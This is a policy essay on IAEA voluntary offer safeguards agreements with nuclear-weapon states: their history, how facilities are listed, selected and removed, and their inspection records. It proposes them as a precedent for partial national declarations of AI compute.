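# Voluntary offer lists in nuclear safeguards as a precedent for partial declarations of AI compute

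## What are voluntary offer agreements, and why do nuclear-weapon states accept inspections?

A voluntary offer agreement is a safeguards agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and a state that already has nuclear weapons. The five states with such agreements are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as "nuclear-weapon states". The treaty does not oblige them to accept inspections, but each has offered some or all of its civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses a few of those to inspect.

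Governments may one day face a similar choice about whether to declare all, some, or none of the data centers that train AI systems. A partial list is probably the easiest to agree on, but it is hard to say how useful it would be. Governments can learn from more than forty years of practice with the nuclear lists.

### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to detect, in good time, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material (8 kilograms for plutonium, by the IAEA's figure) from civilian use to weapons. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a fact sheet from DTIRP, a Pentagon programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections, lists four components: accounting and reporting, on-site inspections, measurements of the material, and containment and surveillance (in practice, seals and cameras).

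Accounting is the core of it, and it works much like a bank audit. The operator divides a plant into "material balance areas" and keeps books for each. Over any period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records with the amount measured there. The difference would be zero with perfect scales and no residue in the pipes. In real plants it never is, so inspectors take their own measurements and ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain. The technical conclusion of an inspection is this figure for each area, with its limits of accuracy, as in the Soviet agreement that the IAEA published in *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

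In the early 1980s, inspectors visited American power reactors about every two months, according to *L'offre volontaire des Etats-Unis* by Houck, a safeguards specialist at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The inspectors went through the records, checked the seals on the reactor's pressure vessel and reviewed images from the cameras over the spent-fuel store. When they verified the stock, they counted and identified the fuel and tested randomly chosen items with radiation detectors.

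In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to figures from its symposium reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Most of that work has little to do with the five nuclear-weapon states.

### The treaty's bargain

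The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, according to the IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements*. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all that material. Many states have also adopted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and, in most states, wider access, so that it can look for undeclared activity. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997. A state with a comprehensive agreement that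 wants a protocol must accept the whole text, while a nuclear-weapon state may choose which measures to accept. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which also had additional protocols in force.

The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. This was logical because safeguards exist to catch a state turning civilian material into bombs, and the treaty does not forbid these five states to have bombs. Citing David Fischer's history of the IAEA, Hibbs (2013) writes in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* that for many years after the agency's founding in 1957, nobody seriously proposed safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states. Many of the treaty's advocates wanted above all to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

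### The complaint, and the offers of December 1967

Industrial states without nuclear weapons objected that the draft treaty would send inspectors to their reactors and fuel plants but not to those of their American and British competitors. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community raised this in 1967, during the Geneva negotiations. Much of the objection was commercial. They feared that inspections might interrupt production and add costs, and that inspectors with access to plants and records might carry off industrial secrets. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, written by von Baeckmann while an adviser to the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, adds that firms also worried about the confidentiality of their contracts.

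Houck points out that there was too little experience of safeguards in commercial plants at the time to tell whether the fears were justified. The negotiators also failed to draft an acceptable treaty clause that would put safeguards on the nuclear-weapon states. By the end of 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the NPT, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, an account by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

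President Lyndon Johnson answered on 2 December 1967, in a speech for the 25th anniversary of the first sustained fission reaction. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would also open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those "with direct national security significance". In the passage that Houck reproduces, the offer covers both government and private activities, including the fuel in the utilities' power reactors and the plants that make and reprocess that fuel.

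The British offer followed two days later. According to Hansard (1967), Frederick Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that Britain would accept similar safeguards, with exclusions only for national security, once the non-nuclear states had accepted theirs. He said the offer was meant to assist the negotiations. One Member of Parliament observed that Johnson had named about 80 American civil reactors, and asked which British plants would be open to inspection. Mulley replied that they would have to be identified later. Another member asked whether France would follow, which Mulley thought unlikely. He could not promise anything for the Soviet Union or China either. All three eventually made offers, but France signed its agreement more than ten years after that exchange, the Soviet Union more than seventeen and China more than twenty.

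American officials thought the offers worked. The State Department's history calls the two offers instrumental in winning over the key industrial countries, and Houck concluded that the American one had achieved its aim of getting the treaty's safeguards article accepted. Because both assessments come from the American side, which made one of the offers, statements by West Germany and Japan are better evidence. Both countries publicly stressed the importance of the offers, and von Baeckmann cites the declaration that West Germany made when it signed the treaty. These statements show that the offers addressed a real complaint of the two governments, though they don't prove that either would otherwise have stayed out of the treaty.

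### The five agreements

Turning the offers into agreements took a decade or more, partly because the United States chose to wait. Johnson had said the American offer would apply once other countries came under safeguards. The United States sent its agreement to the IAEA's board in September 1976, when agreements with the European Community and Japan were expected soon. Those two entered into force in February and December 1977, respectively.

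The IAEA publishes each agreement as a numbered information circular, or INFCIRC. The French agreement is available in Spanish as *Texto del Acuerdo de 27 de julio de 1978 entre Francia* (1981), and the Chinese agreement is available in French as *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) gives the date the British agreement entered into force.

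| State | Date of agreement | In force | IAEA document |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1976 | 14 August 1978 | INFCIRC/263 |
| United States | 18 November 1977 | 9 December 1980 | INFCIRC/288 |
| France | 27 July 1978 | 12 September 1981 | INFCIRC/290 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 21 February 1985 | 10 June 1985 | INFCIRC/327 |
| China | 20 September 1988 | 18 September 1989 | INFCIRC/369 |

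Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, was also a party to the British and French agreements. Britain has since left Euratom, and an agreement between Britain and the IAEA alone replaced the original British one at the end of 2020.

The agreements differ most in breadth. The American and British agreements cover all civilian nuclear activity, subject to a national security exclusion that lets the state keep out whatever bears directly on its security. France offered only the nuclear material that it chose to designate. The Soviet Union offered some of its peaceful facilities, including several power stations and research reactors, "as an act of good will". China announced at the IAEA in September 1985 that it would offer some of its civilian nuclear facilities. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes that offer as covering the country's civilian nuclear facilities, without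 limiting it to some of them, but Hibbs groups China's agreement with the French and Soviet ones as narrower than the American and British ones. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, so the treaty placed no duties on them when they signed their agreements.

The IAEA inspected few facilities even in states that made broad offers. It could not afford to visit everything on the lists, and governments agreed early on that it should sample. McGoldrick, a State Department official, wrote in 1995 that the agency typically selected one to three of some 230 facilities in the United States.

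### What the agreements were for

According to the first page of the American agreement, the United States made its offer to encourage states to join the NPT, by demonstrating to states without nuclear weapons that "they would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage" by safeguards. The British preamble has nearly the same wording. The French and Soviet preambles don't mention commerce. They refer to encouraging more states to accept safeguards, and the Soviet one adds the development of safeguards techniques. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still describes such agreements as a way to allay concern about commercial disadvantage.

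The inspections themselves therefore had to show equal treatment. If the IAEA had been more lenient at an American fuel plant, inspecting it would have reassured nobody in Japan or West Germany. So the American agreement requires the IAEA to follow the same procedures at selected plants that it uses for similar material in similar facilities in states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet agreement has the same rule.

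Inside a facility, the IAEA verifies under a comprehensive agreement that material is not *diverted* to nuclear weapons, whereas under a voluntary offer it verifies that material is not *withdrawn* from the facility except as the agreement provides. The Soviet agreement is typical in allowing withdrawals. If the state intends to withdraw material from a selected facility, it notifies the IAEA, and safeguards on that material end.

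A nuclear-weapon state can remove civilian plutonium from inspection and make warheads from it without breaking any commitment, as long as it notifies the IAEA first and no other promise, such as a supplier's condition of sale, covers that plutonium. If it moved the plutonium without notice, inspectors should detect the removal, and the state would be in breach of the agreement, but only for failing to give notice. According to the State Department's history, the American offer places no limits on what the United States may do with its nuclear material, and the United States may transfer material from a listed site to an unlisted one.

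Voluntary offer agreements do not forbid a state from making nuclear weapons, and the inspections do not check whether it does. The preambles to the American and Soviet agreements both state that the agreements' purpose must "differ necessarily" from that of agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA limits its yearly findings accordingly. Its 2024 conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states covers only nuclear material in the selected facilities where it had applied safeguards. Von Baeckmann defended the practice but wrote that it makes no direct contribution to non-proliferation.

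Nuclear-weapon states accepted inspections first as a concession to secure the treaty they wanted. Von Baeckmann lists further reasons that came up in Vienna over the years. Inspectors could train at advanced plants and try out new techniques there. The IAEA could compare both sides' records of nuclear shipments between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. And a state that wanted its own nationals to work as inspectors abroad could hardly refuse to receive inspectors at home.

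Another reason nuclear-weapon states accept inspections is that they give up little. The state decides what affects its national security, it can take a site off the list, and the IAEA visits only a handful of the sites that remain. DTIRP still names the possible loss of classified and proprietary information to inspectors as the main American security concern, but a government can avoid the worst of that risk by keeping its sensitive sites off the list.

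The demand for equality continued after the negotiations that produced it. Hibbs reports that at the IAEA board's June 2013 meeting, one governor urged all nuclear-weapon states to widen their offers, especially to enrichment and reprocessing plants, the two kinds of plant that can produce material for weapons. Hibbs judged that politics and money had by then compromised Johnson's idea of universal and equal inspection.

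### The same idea applied to computing power

Applying the comparison to AI requires a few terms. An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. A data center is a building or campus that houses these chips, often many thousands, with the power, cooling and cabling they need to work together. In a training run, a developer passes a huge body of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers step by step until its output improves. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

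Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that has become a common yardstick, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second in the number format usual for training. Real runs reach only part of that speed. If 10,000 H100s work for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their peak, the total is

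10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. For example, a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

In a compute declaration, a state would disclose its stock of AI compute. At a minimum, it would give the location and operator of each data center, the number and type of chips there, and their total in H100-equivalents. A fuller declaration might add the site's electric power and the large training runs it had hosted, with the FLOP used by each. A partial compute declaration covers some of a state's data centers or chips, and the state does not claim that it is complete. Any compute left out is undeclared compute, whether or not a rule required the state to include it. A state could therefore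 hold a lot of undeclared compute without breaking a promise, much as the United States leaves its weapons plants off the list it gives to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

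## How is a facility listed, selected for inspection and removed?

In the United States, the government decides which plants go on the eligible list, and the IAEA decides which of them to inspect. Neither needs the other's approval. The government can later take a plant off the list, even if inspectors are already working there. For example, suppose a company wants to build an American plant that makes fuel for power reactors.

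### Getting onto the list

A company planning a nuclear plant in the United States applies for a licence to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian plants. The NRC then nominates the future plant for the eligible list, according to its *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. The list includes every plant that the NRC licenses, except where the government has found activities of direct national security significance, and federal regulations require a plant to cooperate if the IAEA selects it. The offer is therefore voluntary for the United States but not for the companies that own the plants. The Department of Energy nominates its own sites, which do not need an NRC licence.

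Federal agencies then check whether the plant is "associated with activities of direct national security significance", the test for the national security exclusion. The Department of Defense does its own check, under the rules in its *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019). An official called the Nuclear Treaty Manager circulates the proposed list to the armed services and other parts of the department. They have 60 calendar days to name any plant that must come off, for instance because inspectors there might gain access to a nearby military site. The manager tells the State Department which plants to leave out before the list goes to Congress.

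Congress has another 60 days to review the changes, as Hanks (2014), an NRC official, explains in *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States*. If Congress does not object, the State Department sends the list to the IAEA.

Together, these two reviews can take four months, and some updates have taken far longer. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a web page from December 2020, shows the 2019 update to the NRC's part of the list as still awaiting approval. The IAEA may therefore be choosing from a list that is a year or more out of date. This delay hardly matters for reactors, which run for decades, but it would matter more for data centers.

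The NRC publishes its part of the list in *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), a 43-page document whose entries contain little information. The entry for the first reactor at Diablo Canyon in California gives the operator and its address, the docket and licence numbers, the reactor type, the capacity (3,411 megawatts of heat and 1,120 of electricity) and the date commercial operation began, 7 May 1985. It does not give the amount of uranium or plutonium on the site. Closed reactors stay on the list while their owners dismantle them.

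### How the IAEA selects

The full American list, including Department of Energy sites, had close to 300 facilities by December 2020, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. Being listed has no practical effect on most of them. The IAEA may apply safeguards at any listed facility but is not required to, and a facility has no obligations to the IAEA until the IAEA selects it.

Governments settled on this arrangement largely because of cost. In 1970 and 1971, nearly 50 of them worked out the terms of the new safeguards agreements in a committee in Vienna. The American and British offers covered as many facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states had between them, so inspecting all the facilities offered would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that were of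 advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the proposal. When the IAEA's board approved the American agreement in 1976, the head of the agency said it would use those criteria.

Before the IAEA selects a plant, it discusses it with the US government to check that inspections there would serve their purpose, and it usually receives some preliminary information. The NRC lists three usual reasons for selecting a plant: the plant trades internationally, the IAEA could learn something there that would help it in other countries, or the US government has asked for inspections to promote a non-proliferation goal.

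When the IAEA selects plants, Article 2 of the agreement also requires it to take into account that the US government must avoid discriminating between American firms in similar positions. If the IAEA inspected one fuel manufacturer for years and never its competitors, that firm could complain of the kind of disadvantage that Japan and West Germany had feared.

### What the plant must do after selection

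Suppose the IAEA selects the fuel plant on 10 March. The US government then has 45 days, until 24 April, to send the plant's design information. It must also send an initial inventory of the plant's nuclear material as of 31 March, the end of the month of selection. The inventory is due within 30 days of that date, by 30 April.

The operator supplies the design information by filling in an IAEA questionnaire, which the NRC and other agencies check. It covers:

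- the plant's purpose, capacity and location
- its layout, and the form, location and flow of nuclear material inside it
- features that affect accounting, seals and cameras
- the operator's own procedures for measuring and recording material

Completing the questionnaire takes expert work, because it includes a proposal for how to divide the plant into material balance areas and where to measure. Hanks warns that a badly planned division can seriously damage the inspection plan the IAEA builds on it. The division may also differ from the one the operator uses for the NRC. At an enrichment plant, for example, the operator may have to split a single NRC area into several for the IAEA.

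Several rules protect secrets at this stage. The questionnaire may not contain classified information. If a drawing is especially sensitive, the government can keep it on American premises and let the IAEA study it there. The government can also ask for a separate material balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors can account for the material entering and leaving that step.

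From then on, the IAEA must receive details of any change in the plant's stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. The government must also send a full material balance within 30 days of each physical stocktake. The operator must keep the underlying records for at least five years. American plants already send similar data to a national accounting system, which converts the figures into the IAEA's format, so much of the extra work is matching the two sets of codes.

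The IAEA and the US government, with help from the operator, then negotiate a "facility attachment", which sets out how safeguards will work at that plant, including where inspectors may go and what equipment they may install. The agreement sets a target of 90 days for this, but the first negotiations took much longer. The IAEA chose its first two reactors and a fuel plant in early 1981, and their attachments came into force only in early 1982. The agreement allows "ad hoc" inspections before an attachment is in force, partly to verify the initial inventory.

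### Inspections under full selection

Once the attachment is in force, the IAEA can make routine inspections. During these, inspectors have access only to the plant's records and its "strategic points", the places where they can get the information they need to check the accounts.

The agreement also caps the time that inspectors may spend on routine inspections. It counts in person-days, each of which is up to eight hours of access by one inspector. A reactor's yearly limit is 50 person-days. For a plant making ordinary reactor fuel, the limit is

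100 + 0.4 × *E* person-days,

where *E* is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. If the plant handles 400 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 per cent enrichment, then

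*E* = 400,000 × 0.04² = 640,

and the limit is 356 person-days a year. For plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit is never lower than 450 person-days. These are ceilings, and the agreement tells the IAEA to do no more than effective safeguards require.

The IAEA normally gives a week's notice of a routine inspection at a fuel plant of this kind, and names the inspectors who will come. At plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the minimum notice is 24 hours. The IAEA may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The United States can reject any inspector the IAEA proposes, but the IAEA's board can consider the matter if repeated refusals hinder inspections.

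Each visit typically begins and ends with a meeting. In between, inspectors do their usual work with records, seals and cameras, and may also check the operator's instruments and take samples for laboratory analysis. An NRC employee must accompany them throughout, and the operator provides its own safety and security escorts. Hanks notes that this becomes very difficult during the annual stocktake, when five, six or more inspectors may be working in different parts of a plant.

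The government may shield a sensitive process from view during an inspection. The NRC explains that the operator must then make a reasonable effort to let inspectors collect the necessary data another way.

### Reporting-only selection

The IAEA can also select a plant for reports alone. This option comes from the Initial Protocol, a supplement to the American agreement. Australia and several other states without nuclear weapons wanted every listed plant to bear some of the burden of safeguards, so they proposed that plants not chosen for inspection should still supply design information and accounts. The IAEA worried that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators therefore let the agency request reports from as many or as few of the listed plants as it likes.

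The operator does nearly the same paperwork as under full selection. It fills in the same questionnaire, supplies an initial inventory by the same deadline, and sends the same reports on changes in stock. Inspectors may visit, with at least a week's notice, to check that the plant matches its design information. But the Initial Protocol does not provide for routine, ad hoc or special inspections, so the IAEA cannot count the fuel or measure the uranium to test the figures it receives.

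The URENCO enrichment plant at Eunice, New Mexico, was in this position in December 2020. The IAEA knew the plant's design and received its accounting reports, but did not verify its stock of uranium. Such reports are still useful without inspections because they improve the IAEA's knowledge of material going to other countries. If an American fuel plant ships uranium to Japan, for example, inspectors can check what arrives there, but they do not check what remains at the American plant.

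The IAEA can move a plant from reporting-only selection to full inspection. It can also stop inspecting a plant but keep it on reporting-only selection, in which case the existing design information carries over.

### Taking a plant off the list

Inspections of the fuel plant can end in two ways. The IAEA can drop the plant from its selection, perhaps to free inspectors for another facility. The plant then stays on the eligible list, and the IAEA may select it again. Or the United States can remove the plant from the list.

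Article 1(b) of the American agreement lets the United States "add facilities to or remove facilities from that list as it deems appropriate". To remove a facility under Article 34, the government must name it and give the date of removal. If the IAEA has selected the facility, the government must also give advance notice and state the quantity and composition of the nuclear material there. In "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define, it may remove a selected facility without advance notice.

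Safeguards on the material in the plant end at the time the government specifies. The government does not have to give a reason, and Article 34 does not set a minimum notice period or provide for a final inspection. The IAEA has the last figures it verified and the figures in the notice, but no right to follow the material afterwards.

The government can also leave the plant on the list and, after notifying the IAEA, withdraw only some of its material.

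One obligation does restrict removals. Some material in the United States has been subject to safeguards under separate agreements with the IAEA. The voluntary offer agreement replaces those safeguards while it is in force, but Article 22 requires the two sides to keep at least an equivalent amount of material, of equivalent composition, under inspection. In August 1981, for example, the IAEA selected a disused government research reactor with plutonium in storage, and this selection satisfied an existing obligation to safeguard two kilograms of plutonium. As long as such an obligation lasts, the government can withdraw the plutonium only if it puts an equivalent amount under safeguards somewhere else.

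The United States listed the Portsmouth centrifuge plant, a government enrichment plant in Ohio, in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it for inspection in August. Inspectors made some unannounced visits to the halls that held the centrifuges. The Department of Energy cancelled the project in June 1985 and removed the nuclear material the following month, and the plant came off the list. Because this was an ordinary closure, it is weak evidence of how the IAEA or other governments would react if the United States removed a working plant for military reasons.

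### Who decides what national security covers

The United States decides what has "direct national security significance", which is not among the 19 terms defined in Article 90 of the agreement. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says the United States has sole authority over which facilities are eligible. It explains the right of removal as a way to deal with plants that become associated with national security work. That reading is narrower than Article 1(b), which lets the government remove a plant for any reason it thinks appropriate.

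The Pentagon's rules lean towards exclusion. If officials lack essential information about a plant, the Pentagon applies the exclusion until they get it. The exclusion can cover a civilian plant with no military work if its location or links with a military site might give inspectors access to that site. The Pentagon may also require a plant's removal, for a fixed period or indefinitely, after a change in operations, purchases, threats or security requirements, even if the plant is already under IAEA safeguards. If another department disagrees, the government handles the dispute internally, without the IAEA.

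These rules make sense for a military that wants to protect its secrets, but they also mean that outsiders can't infer much from a plant's absence from the list. A plant may be left off because it does weapons work, because it sits near a base that does something unrelated to nuclear weapons, or because the paperwork isn't finished.

### Access beyond the selected plants

The additional protocol gives the IAEA some access beyond the plants it has selected. The United States declares further nuclear-related sites and activities under it, and the IAEA can ask to visit them. The national security exclusion applies here too. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* forbids the government to declare any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or to let the IAEA inspect one under the protocol. The President must send Congress the list of declared sites,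 with reasons for each entry, 60 days before it goes to the IAEA.

If a visit might expose something sensitive, the Pentagon prefers "managed access", in which inspectors enter under restrictions that keep them away from it. If restrictions would not be enough, the Pentagon applies the exclusion and keeps the inspectors out.

American law is especially strict about environmental sampling, in which inspectors test places such as soil, water or dust for traces of nuclear material that can reveal undeclared activity. The President may allow sampling only after reporting to Congress that it won't give the IAEA access to national security sites or information, and that it is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared activity in a *non-nuclear-weapon* state. Congress added that "setting a good example of cooperation" does not meet the necessity requirement. The law therefore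 rules out sampling whose only purpose is to look for undeclared activity in the United States.

### How the five states' terms differ

Adams (2017), a State Department official, writes in *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements* that all five nuclear-weapon states also have an additional protocol in force, and that few people understand how their obligations differ from one another.

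Britain's terms are the strictest of those compared here. Under its post-Brexit agreement, which the IAEA published as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), Britain may delete a site from its list only for national security reasons and must always give advance notice. In principle, the IAEA could take a questionable deletion to arbitration. But the agreement doesn't define national security or require Britain to justify a deletion, so the stricter wording probably constrains Britain less than it seems to.

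Every site on the British list must supply design information and nuclear material accounts, which ONR, the nuclear regulator, sends to the IAEA whether or not the IAEA has chosen the site for routine inspections. The IAEA can also make ad hoc inspections at any listed site to verify the initial report on that site. In the United States, by contrast, a listed plant sends the IAEA nothing until the IAEA selects it. Anyone drafting a list of data centers would have to decide whether sites must report once they are listed or only once they are selected.

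France keeps more discretion because the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981) lets it remove sites from its list at any time without having to cite national security. It must inform Euratom and the IAEA of changes to the list and notify them before it withdraws material. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply at the French and British sites it chooses, but only the right under the American and Soviet agreements.

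The Soviet agreement, which now binds Russia, lets the state change its list "as it deems appropriate", the same words as in the American text. In the version the IAEA published, the agency's selection of a facility takes effect as soon as the state receives notice of it. After consultation, either side can end the Soviet or British agreement with six months' notice if it considers that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

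The additional protocols are harder to compare because each nuclear-weapon state chose which measures to accept. For example, a protocol may require reports about nuclear trade without opening more sites to inspectors. So even when a protocol is in force, the IAEA may not be able to go beyond the selected sites.

| State | What it offers | Who selects sites for inspection | Removal of sites or material | Access beyond selected sites under the additional protocol |
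|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All civilian facilities without direct national security significance | IAEA, from the American list | Sites at any time, normally with advance notice if selected; material on advance notice | Yes, to declared locations, subject to the national security exclusion |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear material in all civilian facilities, except for national security exclusions | IAEA, from the British list | Sites and material for national security reasons only, on advance notice | Depends on the measures that Britain accepted |
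| France | Nuclear material that France designates | IAEA, from the French list | Sites at any time, with notice of the change; material on advance notice | Depends on the measures that France accepted |
| Russia | Peaceful facilities that Russia designates | IAEA, from the Russian list | Sites as Russia deems appropriate; material on notice | Depends on the measures that Russia accepted |
| China | Civilian facilities that China offers | IAEA, from the Chinese list | The NPT does not oblige China to keep any site on offer | Depends on the measures that China accepted |

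## What have inspectors selected, and what did it achieve?

In 2024 the IAEA had ten facilities under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states. That year it carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities worldwide, so the five states had fewer than 1% of them. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, a yearly survey of nuclear policy, takes the breakdown from the IAEA's annual report.

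| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | 2 |
| France | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | 3 |
| Russia | 1 storage facility | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities | 3 |
| United States | 1 storage facility | 1 |

Only one of the ten is a power reactor. The other nine store nuclear material, enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make new fuel. This fits Article 6 of the American agreement, under which the IAEA should concentrate on the stages where someone could readily make material for weapons, and do as little as possible elsewhere.

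The same IAEA figures cover three states that never joined the NPT. India had 16 facilities under safeguards, Pakistan had 10 and Israel had one. India alone had more than the five nuclear-weapon states combined. The agreements with these three states cover particular facilities, so the IAEA does not have to choose from a list.

### How much inspection this involves

The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in the nuclear-weapon states, but French and British authorities publish their own counts. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, divided into 38 material balance areas. The IAEA selected three: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant, and a plant at Marcoule that makes fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium. Inspectors made 10 visits to the three plants and spent 61 person-days there.

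That is very little for such sensitive plants. The American agreement sets a yearly ceiling of at least 450 person-days for a single plant that handles plutonium. The comparison overstates the gap, since the IAEA need not use its full allowance, and Euratom's inspectors also cover all civilian nuclear material in France. Still, IAEA inspectors can visit a French plant only a few times a year while it counts as "under IAEA safeguards".

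ONR counted 37 IAEA inspections in Britain in its report for 2024. Some may have been outside the three facilities in the table, because the IAEA can make ad hoc inspections at other sites on the British list. Britain no longer has Euratom inspectors, which may help explain why the IAEA went there more often than to France. Together, the British and French visits equal about 1.5 per cent of the IAEA's worldwide total, if a visit means roughly the same thing in all three counts.

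### The American record since 1980

When the American agreement took effect in December 1980, the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 facilities. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the IAEA made its first selections in early 1981. About every two years from then until 1988, it chose two power reactors and a different commercial fuel plant, and dropped the previous three. In early 1982 it also selected two fuel plants that only had to submit reports. By the end of 1984, every commercial U.S. plant that made fuel for power reactors had come under inspection or reporting.

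The NRC gives two different totals for the plants that inspectors visited. On a page about its own role, the NRC counts 13 licensed facilities that the IAEA selected and inspected at various times between 1980 and 2005:

- six commercial power reactors
- five plants that made fuel from low-enriched uranium
- two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium

The NRC's page on implementing safeguards gives a count of only 12 since 1980. The NRC last updated both pages on the same day in December 2020, so a new inspection between updates can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation, which the NRC does not confirm, is double counting. The two dilution projects are activities rather than plants, and if one of them took place at a fuel plant already counted, the 13 entries would correspond to 12 plants.

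With either total, inspectors have reached about 5 per cent of the licensed plants on the list. The NRC puts the number of these plants at more than 250, but this figure is also uncertain because NRC web pages define it differently. One describes it as the number of plants eligible for selection, and the page on the U.S.-IAEA agreement as the number placed on the list since the agreement began, which would include any since removed. The NRC's July 2008 web page *International Safeguards* gives separate figures. By then, the United States had made more than 300 facilities eligible at one time or another. About 265 were on the list that year, including about 240 NRC licensees.

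The remaining 25 or so did not hold NRC licences. Most were probably Department of Energy sites, which the NRC's totals of 12 and 13 leave out. They include the disused research reactor that the IAEA chose in 1981, the Portsmouth centrifuge plant, and the stores of surplus weapons material that the IAEA began inspecting in the 1990s.

As of December 2020, the IAEA had not selected any licensed plant for inspection since 2010, though four were sending it reports, the same number as in 2008. The single American storage facility in the 2024 table is therefore almost certainly a government site. If so, inspectors were no longer checking any of the commercial plants for which the United States originally made its offer.

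### Why the IAEA chooses so few

Cost was the main reason, from the beginning, for inspecting only a sample of plants. Full inspections would have doubled the safeguards budget, and the governments that wanted equal treatment would have had to help pay for them. The preamble to the American agreement therefore states that the IAEA should spend no more on carrying out the agreement than its purpose requires. Because that purpose was to reassure competitors, inspecting a sample could serve it as well as inspecting every plant.

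The French figures give a rough idea of how much work wider coverage would take. Inspecting three plants took 61 person-days, or about 20 each. At that rate, inspecting 250 American plants would take about 5,000 person-days a year, more than 80 times the French total. The actual number could be lower, because an ordinary reactor needs less work than a reprocessing plant, or higher, because the United States has no equivalent of Euratom to share the work.

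The IAEA also gives priority to inspections in states without nuclear weapons, because it has a duty to apply safeguards there. If money or staff run short, inspections of American plants are the easiest to drop. Those inspections could not reveal a new nuclear-weapon state, because the United States already has nuclear weapons.

The grounds for selection have also moved away from the 1976 criteria, which were advanced design and commercial sensitivity. One reason the NRC gave in 2020, trade, is still related to the original complaint. Selecting a facility because the host government requested it does less to reassure other countries, because the host is then choosing what to show.

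### Did the inspections show equal treatment?

For American fuel companies, the early record is fairly good. Rotating inspections spread the burden among competitors, and reporting covered the plants that inspectors were not visiting. The IAEA had to use the same procedures as in states without nuclear weapons, so a Japanese or West German company could see its American rivals undergoing the same kind of inspection.

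Inspectors covered an American plant in the rotation for about two years, but a comparable Japanese or West German plant for as long as it handled nuclear material. They never inspected most American reactors. The inspections therefore showed that commercial plants could operate under safeguards, but did not place an equal burden on American plants and their foreign rivals.

The burden has since become uneven among the nuclear-weapon states. In 2024 the IAEA safeguarded enrichment plants in Britain, France and China but none in the United States. The URENCO plant in New Mexico was only sending reports when the NRC last described it. A European enrichment company could reasonably object that its American competitors face a lighter burden. The United States made its offer in the 1960s to address this same complaint.

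### What inspectors learned

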